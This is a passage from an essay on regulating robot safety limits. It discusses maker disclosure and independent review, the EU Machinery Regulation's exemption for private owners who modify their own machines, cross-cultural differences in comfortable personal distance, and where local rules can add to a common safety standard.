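These are good reasons to supervise makers, but not to let every user remove the limits. A maker should have to publish each safety limit and the hazard it addresses, and an independent reviewer should be able to check it. A speed limit near people would pass easily, while a ban on another company's battery would need evidence of a hazard. The Machinery Regulation provides part of this by letting authorities demand source code when they need it to check that a machine meets the safety requirements.

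Under the regulation, a business that makes a substantial safety-related change to a machine takes on the maker's legal duties, but a private person who changes their own machine for their own use doesn't. This exemption is reasonable for someone who lives alone, but visitors harmed by the change may only have a claim against an uninsured owner. Owners therefore shouldn't be free to remove a robot's protections for other people.

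### Does one rule suit every place?

Another objection is that a single rule would impose one society's habits on everyone. How close people like others to stand, for example, varies between countries. In a 2017 study of almost 9,000 people in 42 countries, Agnieszka Sorokowska and colleagues found that participants in Argentina were, on average, comfortable with a stranger less than 80 cm away, while those in Romania wanted more than 1.2 m. A robot that kept the same distance in both countries could seem rudely close in Romania or cold in Argentina.

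This is a good argument for letting countries, households and guests choose the robot's distance, voice and manners. It is a much weaker argument against limits on injury, because hot coffee burns a child just as badly in either city. Some customs also favour those who already have power. If a household expects its servants to keep out of the way, a robot that learned this custom might pass a human cleaner faster and closer than it passes the family.

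Local conditions can still justify different safety rules, as when a nursing home needs a lower speed limit than an office. EU countries can't block a machine that complies with the Machinery Regulation on grounds the regulation covers, but they may add rules to protect people where it is used, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machine that are incompatible with the regulation. A country could therefore limit delivery robots to walking pace in hospitals without requiring makers to build a different robot for each country.
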